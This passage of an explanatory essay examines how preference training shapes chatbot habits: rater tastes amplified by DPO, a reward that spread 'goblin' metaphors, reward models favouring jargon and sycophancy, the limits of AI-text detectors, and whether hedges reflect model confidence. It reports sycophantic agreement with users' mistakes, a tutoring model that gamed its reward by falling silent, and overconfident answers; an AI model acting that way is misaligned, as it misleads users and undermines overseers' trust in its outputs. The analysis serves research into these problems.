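This figure rests on 4,039 ratings out of a possible 8,000. The researchers excluded 187 participants, or 46.8%, mostly for failing attention checks and otherwise for answering too few questions or reading impossibly fast. They note that other online studies lose similar shares. The exclusions make the data cleaner but less like the commercial ratings the study imitates. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use impressive vocabulary as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, removing the hastiest participants would make the preference look too small. If those participants were instead clicking at random, commercial ratings that include such people would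 show an even weaker preference than 52.4%.

The statistics are also less secure than the paper suggests. Its main test gives p < 0.01 but treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 and each pair received about 135. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, with p < 0.001, but this compares the preference with zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. A slight preference is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

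The experiment found no evidence that raters' tastes caused the rise of "nuanced", the word that increased most in the study. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word may have stood out too much, as "delve" had. Commercial raters who worked before such words became notorious may have felt differently.

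Even if raters like these words, many users complain about them. Juzek and Ward note that raters tend to be young and live in the Global South, while most of the criticism comes from the Global North. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so raters may be ahead of a change in the language. The task could also matter. A paid rater comparing two unfamiliar abstracts may take "underscores" as a sign of competence, but find it tiresome in the tenth email of the day. In either case, the model would have learned what its raters preferred under the conditions in which they worked.

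### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Training can greatly amplify a small preference, so a preference of only 52.4% could explain why some words become ten or twenty times as common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, shows how this happens in two steps, using the standard mathematics of preference training.

The first step turns choices into rewards. In the usual model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

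P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

Solving this for the difference gives the logarithm of the odds. For a preference of 52.4%, that is ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096.

The second step trains the model to earn a high reward without changing too much. Developers want to limit the change because the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from, and because a model that chased reward alone might end up giving the same answer every time. So the training maximises

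average reward − β × drift

where drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), and β sets how heavily it counts. At the optimum, an answer's reward minus β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) must be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting some probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

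and for two competing answers

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

Dividing by β makes a small difference large. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.096 multiplies the odds of the wordier answer by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. With β at 0.05, it multiplies them by about 6.8. A model that originally chose the wordier of two versions 10% of the time would, after training, choose it 22% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second, even though raters were almost indifferent. A single rater's choice provides almost no information, but the reward model learns from many thousands of choices, and a consistent preference remains when the random variation cancels out.

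This illustration is not an estimate for Llama. Nobody outside Meta knows how its raters would have judged these abstracts, the values of β are invented, and real training only approximates the optimum. The 52.4% also applies to whole abstracts that differed in many words, so the multipliers don't measure the growth of any one word. The formula also works in the other direction. If raters chose the version with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would cut that version's odds to about a quarter. Amplification can therefore explain how raters' slight preference for a word becomes a model's strong habit, but it cannot explain why a model would overuse a word that raters disliked.

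### The goblins

Outsiders have to infer what a reward did from the finished model, but in one case the developer traced a verbal habit to a particular reward. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led to a check of the model's language, and a safety researcher who had noticed some strange metaphors asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

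The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT let users select a personality, and one option, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

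The instruction to be playful could account for some of this. To look for another cause, the team compared answers to the same task, with and without the creature words, during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. This was unintended, but the reward favoured a playful manner, and creature metaphors were evidently one way to be playful.

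The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction. The words probably spread further when OpenAI reused answers from reinforcement learning as examples for instruction tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had a Nerdy option but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI instructed it to avoid them in Codex, its coding product.

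This is OpenAI's account of its own systems, and the company did not report training a second model without the reward for comparison. But the evidence is unusually consistent, and it shows why it is hard to tell which training stage causes a habit. A model can start overusing a word during reinforcement learning and pass the habit to the next model through instruction tuning. Comparing the later model before and after each stage would then wrongly identify instruction tuning as the origin. Parikh's finding that the overuse of "serendipity" began with instruction tuning may have the same problem, if the example answers came from models that already had the habit.

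The case is less informative about dispositions. The reward was meant to encourage a whole character, and mentions of goblins increased as a side effect. If the character's enthusiasm or overfamiliarity also spread to ordinary conversations, "goblin" would be a marker of a wider change in manner. OpenAI tracked the words but gave no figures for the rest of the personality.

### Does one signal reward both the tic and the agreeableness?

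Chatbot vocabulary and flattery could have a common cause if the same reward models favour both. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, with the majority choice of three people.

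The reward models scored the version with more formatting higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Their preference for jargon seems to come from a slight imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had picked that one 54.4% of the time, a preference not much stronger than the one in Juzek and Ward's experiment. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. This suggests that training a reward model can amplify a slight human preference before the assistant's own training begins.

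The reward models exaggerated the human taste for jargon but not for flattery. They chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was around half the time. This counts against the idea that one general preference for chatbot-like answers explains both tastes. However, when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs, these models picked the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time and also favoured vague answers more than people did. A developer who replaces human raters with such models could therefore reward both vagueness and flattery.

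What the study calls sycophancy is also partly wording. Its sample flattering answer, to a question about the benefits of exercise, opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and praises the question, but it doesn't change any fact to please the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested something closer to a disposition. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, but favoured correction on the majority.

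The researchers next checked whether this difference in scores predicts behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple way to push a model towards higher scores without retraining it. As the number of candidate answers grew, the model agreed with the user's error more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

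Shapira and colleagues also prove a result that applies to markers as well as agreement. Under the formula above, a feature becomes more common after training exactly when the original model's answers that contain it have a higher average exp(reward ÷ β) than those that don't. A phrase can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons.

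Suppose, with invented figures, that a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and that "great question" appears in 60% of its agreeing answers and 20% of its corrections, or 40% overall. The reward does not depend on the phrase but is 0.096 higher for agreement, and β is 0.05. Training then raises agreement from 50% to 87% and use of the phrase from 40% to 55%, so here the marker and the disposition do have a common origin.

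The phrase still doesn't cause the agreement, so deleting it from the finished answers would leave agreement at 87%. Penalising the phrase during training until it disappeared would lower agreement, because it would remove more agreeing answers than corrections, but only to 77%. If the developer instead subtracted 0.096 from the reward of every answer that endorsed an error, the kind of penalty Shapira and colleagues propose, agreement would return to 50% and the phrase's frequency to 40%.

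Even if "great question" and agreement with users' errors had a common origin in one model, the phrase would not reliably predict such agreement in other models. A second developer might reward both cheerful openings and accurate corrections, and its model would say "great question" constantly while agreeing with fewer errors. The two developers might even use the same raters, if one asked them which answer they liked and the other asked which was correct.

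No published experiment has yet separated the two effects in a trained assistant. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed part of the problem by fine-tuning reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. This brought the reward models' choices on jargon and vagueness closer to people's, with almost no loss of general accuracy, so developers can correct such preferences in the reward model itself. The same method slightly reduced agreement with people on sycophancy, because the reward models already favored sycophantic answers slightly less than people did. The next step would be to train one assistant on the original reward model and another on a version corrected only for jargon, then compare how much jargon they use and how often they accept a user's mistakes. If jargon fell and sycophancy stayed the same, the two would have separate causes within the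 reward, even though both came from the same raters.

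## What does it prove that a detector can tell model text from human text?

Word counts show only the differences that someone thought to count. A detector, a program that separates texts written by humans from those written by machines, can use thousands of features. Its accuracy therefore seems to measure, in a single number, how much a model differs from people.

Such a figure would matter to anyone who relies on a model's similarity to people for safety. Preference training, for example, penalises drift to keep the assistant near a base model that learned to imitate human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues explain the hope behind this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). A system that maximises a flawed reward may do something terrible, but one that stays close to a trusted person's behaviour should avoid whatever that person would never do. *Error Bounds of Imitating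 Policies and Environments* (2020) proves a formal version of this for systems that learn by imitation. If an imitator's behaviour diverges little from an expert's, it cannot get much less reward than the expert.

A detector's success shows only that the distributions of model text and human text differ, not how they differ, so it doesn't prove that something is wrong with the model. A model also isn't necessarily as safe as people just because no detector can recognise its text.

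### From accuracy to behaviour

Suppose people and a model answer the same prompts. The *total variation distance* (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. In the notation of *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), slightly simplified:

TV = max over all events E of |P(human text is in E) − P(model text is in E)|

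An event is anything that the text itself settles, such as whether it contains "delve" or whether it calls restaurants a safe investment.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows how TV limits detection. Imagine a detector that knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text, and that receives equal numbers of texts from both. Its best strategy is to name the likelier source every time. It is then wrong whenever a text came from the less likely source, so its error is

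lowest error = ½ × the sum over all texts of the smaller of the two probabilities

That sum is the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. So:

lowest error = (1 − TV) ÷ 2

highest accuracy = (1 + TV) ÷ 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between model text and human text is 0, a detector can only guess. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means that each text could have come from only one of the two sources.

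If the best possible detector is 55% accurate, the total variation distance (TV) between model and human text is 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 0.10. By the definition of TV, no behaviour visible in the text can differ in frequency between the two by more than 10 percentage points. If people endorse a user's bad plan in 20% of their answers, the model does so in 10–30% of its own. This limit applies even to behaviours nobody has thought to test.

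A detector's high accuracy doesn't show that models and people behave differently. Suppose "Indeed" is added to the start of every answer in a copy of a set of human answers, and 1% of the originals already begin that way. A detector that checks only the first word will be right about every altered answer and 99% of the originals. Its accuracy is 99.5%, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets is at least 0.99. Yet the altered answers contain the same advice, mistakes and flattery as the originals.

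A high score can also come from many slight differences. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if two sources differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of their texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. Suppose a phrase appears in 45% of human texts and 55% of a model's. Checking one text for the phrase identifies the source 55% of the time, but counting it across 100 texts from the same source raises this to about 84%. A long text contains many such clues, so a reader may recognise a chatbot's report at once even though each of the chatbot's habits is close to a person's.

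Accuracy can be converted to TV only when there are equal numbers of model and human texts. If a model wrote 1% of a class's essays, a program that labels every essay human is 99% accurate and detects nothing. When the numbers are unequal, a researcher can subtract the share of human texts that a detector flags from the share of model texts it flags. Being flagged is an event, so TV must be at least as large as this difference.

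### What a low score leaves open

The 10-point guarantee requires the best possible detector, and nobody has one. A real detector gives only a lower bound on TV, and detectors can differ enormously. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) compared five of them on the same texts from four small open models, with each detector set to flag 1% of human texts. Binoculars caught 93.5% of the model texts, which puts TV at about 0.92 or more. BERT-Defense caught 0.1%, and someone who had tried only that detector might have concluded that the models wrote like people. But it scored human text as more machine-like than model text in 79% of comparisons, so reversing its scores would have produced a fairly good detector.

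Commercial detectors can mistake a base model's text for human writing. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B continue human passages from their first sentences. GPTZero and Pangram gave the base model's text average probabilities of 96.7% and 98.8% of being human, compared with 30.3% and 17.1% for the instruction-tuned model's text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) likewise found that detectors flag post-trained models more often than base models, and that the gap is largest for the better detectors. These detectors evidently respond more to the style that post-training adds than to machine authorship itself.

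A base model's text can differ from human text even if GPTZero would classify it as human. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that distinguished the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 with 98.3% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.966 between them. Two sources that were both close to human text would also be close to each other, so at least one of these models must have a TV of 0.48 or more from human continuations of the same prompts.

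Even a small total variation distance (TV) between model and human text allows rare but serious behaviour. With a TV of 0.001, the best detector is right 50.05% of the time, yet the model could do something that no person would in one answer per thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result about training. If developers maximise a reward and limit only the model's TV from a trusted source, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. If the reward is flawed, the whole permitted difference goes to the behaviour the developers most wanted to prevent.

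The drift penalty works better because its measure of drift, *KL divergence*, gives much more weight than TV to changes in rare acts. Raising an act's probability from 10% to 11% changes TV by 0.01, as does raising it from one in a million to about 1%, but the second change adds roughly 150 times as much KL divergence. As long as the divergence is finite, an act that was impossible under the old model stays impossible.

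But the penalty keeps a model close to an *imitation* of people, which may give some probability to things that people would never do. Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral to play a teacher, with a reward for positive replies from a simulated student, and capped its KL divergence from the original Mixtral over the conversation. With the looser of two caps, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also fell silent and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original Mixtral's conversations better 89% of the time.

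The bound also covers only the prompts in the sample. Suppose 5% of prompts come from users who are mistaken about something. If a model agreed with all of those users and people agreed with none, the overall frequency of such agreement would differ by only 5 percentage points, which a total variation distance of 0.10 across all prompts allows. The choice of people also matters because, as Schnell points out, a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild taking an exam do not write from the same distribution.

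### Removing the style

If a classifier still works after a text's style is removed, the remaining difference might reveal more about the model. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing models with each other. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier each time, so the results measure how much information about the source remains in the altered text, not how well the original classifier handles it.

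| Version of the answers | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by GPT-4o mini | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by GPT-4o mini | 58.1% |

A detector can still identify a model almost as well after the words in its answers are shuffled. Shuffling destroys the argument but keeps the vocabulary, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify the model. Accuracy also barely drops when the answers are translated, which replaces every English word. The answers evidently contain several overlapping clues, any one of which is enough to identify the model.

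Sun and colleagues infer from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact word choice. That may overstate the result, because a translator normally keeps an answer's length, examples and order of points, and may also keep its lists. A summary removes much of this, and accuracy then drops by almost 40 points, to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times the chance rate, so the models also differed in which points they made or in how much material they gave the summariser.

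Studies that compare models with people also face the problem that a paraphrasing model has its own style. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), Mistral-7B rewrote machine-generated texts three times, with instructions to make them sound more human. A detector still recognised 95% of them. Only 13.1% of the events in the originals survived, so the detector can hardly have been responding to the content. The rewriting also moved one measure of style, the variety of verbs, further from the human level. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a light paraphrase by a small model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect, although a heavier second round cut one detector's success from 99.5% to 67.5%.

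The remedy is to rewrite the human texts too. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same alterations to human and model texts and tested nine detectors. When they paraphrased only the model texts, five detectors became better at ranking them above human texts. When they altered the human texts in the same way, none of the significant gains from paraphrasing or any other alteration remained. The comparison by Sun and colleagues avoids the problem because one model rewrote the answers from all five sources, so the rewriting model's style could not distinguish them.

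Perrone and Romano also had models rewrite both kinds of text. Binoculars flagged 83.0% of model texts that the same model had rewritten, but only 15.1% of human texts that a model had rewritten. For a second detector, FastDetectGPT, the figures were 78.3% and 30.8%. If the detectors responded only to whoever wrote last, the two rates should have been similar, so something of the first author must survive. That could be the ideas, but it may simply be leftover wording, because the models changed about 35% of the words in their own drafts, compared with 60% in people's.

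### Content, emphasis or values

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) removed style more thoroughly by replacing each story with answers to a questionnaire about its plot, characters and structure. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A classifier given only the answers about narrative separated human from model stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100 (macro-F1, which weights the two classes equally). Editing clichés and purple prose out of 278 stories by Gemini lowered the score on those stories only slightly, from 95.5 to 93.9.

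Some of the differences are in plot. For example, 79% of the model stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of the human stories. Others are in *emphasis*, meaning what a text dwells on. Narrators explained the theme 77% of the time in the model stories and 52% of the time in the human ones. Only 38% of the model stories had a morally ambivalent protagonist, compared with 59% of the human stories, which looks more like a difference in *values*.

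Even that finding is weak evidence about conduct. A preference for clear heroes in fiction doesn't show how honest a model is or what it would advise when honesty and kindness conflict. The human authors were also published writers with reasons to avoid the obvious plot, and ordinary people given the same prompts might have moralised as much as the models did. A model also filled in the questionnaires from the full text, so style could have influenced its answers, although they agreed well with those of human readers on a sample.

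Emphasis probably also accounts for much of what survived translation in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. When they asked ChatGPT how the models' answers differed, it described GPT-4o's as detailed and rich in background, and Claude's as concise and limited to essentials. Those differences would remain in Chinese. The level of detail could matter to the woman with the restaurant, who might ignore one line about the risk but take a full paragraph seriously. But it wouldn't show which model would give in if she insisted that restaurants were safe.

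Two models that sound alike may still behave differently. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell the two models apart with only 59.8% accuracy, compared with 96.5% when they had been trained separately and 50% by chance. The models had learned much the same style from the examples, but their values could still differ on questions the test prompts didn't cover. Models can also acquire traits from data that looks unremarkable, so reading the dialogues would not be enough to determine what else they had learned.

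A classifier could measure a disposition if researchers removed everything else from its input. Suppose they gave two models the same mistaken claims and reduced each answer to one label, "agreed" or "corrected". If one model agreed with 40% of the claims and the other with 10%, the TV between the models' labels would be 0.30, and the best possible accuracy would be 65%. That accuracy would depend only on how much more often one model agrees, whereas a classifier could reach 97% on the full answers even if both models agreed equally often. None of these detection studies reduced its texts to choices in this way.

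## Do hedging words report how unsure a model is?

Hedges ought to reveal more about a model than any other marker, because people use words like "possibly" to tell others how sure they are. To test whether a model's hedges also show how sure it is, researchers need a measure of its uncertainty that doesn't depend on its wording. A model picks each word partly at random, so they usually ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

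Suppose someone asks who directed an obscure film. In ten samples, the model names Anna Berg six times and four other people once each. Its *intrinsic confidence* in Berg is then 0.6. But the user sees the answer "It was certainly Anna Berg." The *expressed confidence* of that sentence, how sure it sounds to a reader, is close to 1. A third quantity, *accuracy*, depends on whether Berg directed the film.

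*Faithful hedging* is a match between expressed and intrinsic confidence. *Calibration* is a match between confidence and accuracy. For an answer that makes a single claim, the score for faithfulness is

faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − intrinsic confidence|

"Certainly" therefore scores 1 − |1 − 0.6|, or 0.6. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale drawn from research on how people understand such words, in which "likely" covers confidence from 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" everything above 0.90. If "likely" counts as 0.625, the middle of its range, "It was likely Anna Berg" scores 0.975. Neither score depends on whether Berg directed the film.

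Calibration applies only to a set of answers. In a calibrated model, for example, about 60% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.6 are right. A poorly calibrated model can still hedge faithfully. A model that has learned a false rumour may name the same wrong director ten times out of ten and write "certainly" each time, which gives a faithfulness of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

Repetition is an imperfect measure of confidence. With only ten samples, the standard error of a figure like 0.6 is about 0.15. A model may also repeat an answer out of habit, as many do with "serendipity" when told to pick a word.

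The measure comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. To score a whole model, they sort its answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the groups. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The grouping prevents a model that is nearly always confident from scoring well just by sounding certain. A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of 0.5, because its average faithfulness in each group equals its confidence there, and the groups run evenly from 0 to 1.

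But a model that attached the same hedge to every answer, with an expressed confidence of 0.5, would have a cMFG of 0.75, because 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. That hedge would give no information about the model's confidence in each answer, so a fairly high cMFG doesn't show that a model's hedges vary with its confidence.

### How well the words match

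Yona and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested answered decisively despite considerable uncertainty, and that when the models were asked to hedge, their hedges did not match their uncertainty well. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test in *MetaFaith* to 16 models and ten question sets, ranging from trivia to mathematics. They estimated a model's confidence in each answer from 20 extra samples and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how decisive the answer sounded. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67.

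Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often used no hedges and sounded almost fully certain even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to only 0.50–0.62, even with the best prompt for each model and dataset, so every model remained below the 0.75 that a blanket hedge would score. Only two of the 16 models sounded significantly more decisive on the datasets and prompts where their average confidence was higher.

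These scores depend on the assumption that a hedge means the same from a model as from a person. But a model might write "perhaps" whenever it is about 80% confident, and a user who knew this could still work out the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meet this weaker requirement of using each hedge consistently. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each hedge.

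These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions, where they predicted the confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the error rose to 0.12 to 0.29. The hedges also differed little in confidence. In Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of their confidences was 17% of the mean, or about 0.14 if the mean were 0.8. The models' own confidence varied far more.

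Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one dataset to the next. However, Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, a reader can learn something about confidence from whether there is a hedge, but little more from whether it is "perhaps" or "probably".

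Part of the difficulty is turning a probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants. Each prediction consisted of 100 sampled probabilities, which the models had to describe with one of seven labels, such as "very likely" or "unlikely". They usually chose the same label when asked again, but their labels often ranked the predictions in a different order from the probabilities. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the summary figures did not solve the problem, so a model can choose the wrong word even when given the right number. Six of the nine were small models with four to eight billion parameters, though the test also included GPT-5.4.

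### Hedges and wrong answers

Most users want to know whether an answer is right, and a hedge could help with that even if it poorly matched the model's own confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with accuracy. They trained a small program on human ratings to convert a hedged sentence into a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 17 for GPT-5 using a prompt from earlier research. Ordinary readers disagree more than this suggests, because the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average. They acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

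The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer expresses more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Confidence given as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
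| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

When the researchers asked the question without telling the models to hedge, only GPT-5 mini's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well. With an instruction to hedge, the hedges of the two Claude models and Qwen did this much better, which suggests that these models had information about their likely errors but did not express it by default. GPT-5 also had such information, since its numerical ratings reached 0.72, but its hedges remained almost useless even with the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, although its numerical ratings were not.

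These figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model could improve its score by declining difficult questions without hedging any better. The calibration error, which is the average gap between expressed confidence and accuracy, excludes refusals. With the instruction, this error fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 but stayed at 0.47 for GPT-5, so better hedging accounts for at least part of Claude's improvement.

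A prompt can strengthen the link between hedging and accuracy without making hedges faithful. A model that hedges more on difficult subjects will often hedge when it is wrong, even if its hedges don't reflect how consistently it answers each question. Trying to improve calibration can even make hedges less faithful. Liu, Yona and colleagues tried two calibration methods on GPT-4o Mini, and its cMFG on trivia questions dropped from 0.57 to 0.21 with one and 0.13 with the other.

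### Why training might remove the useful hedges

If models have some information about their own uncertainty, training may have discouraged them from expressing it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human preference data used for RLHF and found that raters were biased against uncertain language. It argued that this bias makes trained assistants less likely to express uncertainty, and that DPO would not help because it would train on the same preferences.

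Later work has also found the bias in reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested significantly preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. A correction to the reward models reduced this bias and made them favour hedges more when an answer was wrong, so preference training doesn't have to penalise hedging.

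Under the formula for preference training, a penalty on every hedge could make the absence of a hedge nearly uninformative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is unsure of half its answers, and that it hedges 60% of those and 10% of the rest. If a hedge lowers the reward by 0.2 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−2), or about 0.14. The model then hedges only 17% of its unsure answers and 1.5% of the others. A hedge is still a strong sign of uncertainty, since the model is unsure of 92% of the answers it hedges, up from 86%. But the chance that it is unsure of an unhedged answer rises from 31% to 46%, close to the 50% that a reader would assume without knowing whether the answer was hedged.

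Formulaic hedges could survive the same training if another reward encourages them. For example, a safety reward might train the model to add a standard warning to any answer about health or money, however sure it is. The model would then use many cautious phrases while its factual answers sounded certain. This is a conjecture, but Liu and Cohan found a similar pattern among individual hedges. The hedges that usually accompanied high confidence matched the model's uncertainty worst and may be automatic. Those that accompanied low confidence seemed more genuine.

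*MetaFaith* reports results for one assistant, Tulu 3 8B, at several stages of training. The correlation between average expressed and intrinsic confidence across datasets and prompts was 0.65 in its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, 0.40 after instruction tuning, −0.08 after DPO, and 0.14 in the finished assistant. We would expect this pattern if preference training weakened the link between hedges and confidence. However, this is a single case, and another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, started at only 0.14. Tulu's cMFG did not fall with the correlation. With the best prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.52 after instruction tuning to 0.55 in the finished assistant.

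### What repairs change

The easiest fix is a better prompt. Liu, Yona and colleagues told models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and gave them examples of hedges. On trivia questions, this raised GPT-4o Mini's cMFG to 0.75, from 0.57 with a basic instruction to hedge. Two-thirds of the gain remained when the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the examples. Much of the gain may therefore come from hedging more. Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, and in all four the confidences associated with different hedges moved closer together. Such a prompt can therefore make an assistant sound less overconfident without making its choice of hedge more informative.

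Eikema and colleagues changed the model itself with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions, measured how often the answers contradicted one another, and added a hedge to each answer to match the model's confidence in it. Then they fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers. When they wrote the hedges into the sentences, cMFG rose from about 0.52 to 0.71 for Tulu 3 8B and to 0.78–0.79 for two OLMo 2 models. The larger OLMo model also improved on two other sets of trivia questions.

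The method aims to change the hedges without changing the answers. It succeeded by one measure, since the total variation distance between the answers before and after tuning was close to the distance between two batches from the untuned model. The larger OLMo model lost 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on the three question sets. But a response counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. The tuned model could write sentences such as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," which would have counted as correct if Elsley had been the director.

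A deeper problem is that labels at the low end of the scale can mislead readers. The tuned OLMo model labelled 54% of its trivia answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". These labels score well on faithfulness because they correctly reflect that the model rarely gave the same answer twice. But a reader would take "It is almost impossible that she directed it" as a confident denial. "I don't know who directed it" would describe the model's state better.

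Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, avoid asking the model to choose hedges at all. They first train it to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence. The reward depends mainly on whether these numbers match the agreement among its samples, with further rewards for accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will match. If a response has above-average faithfulness, the training multiplies its credit for faithfulness by

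2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

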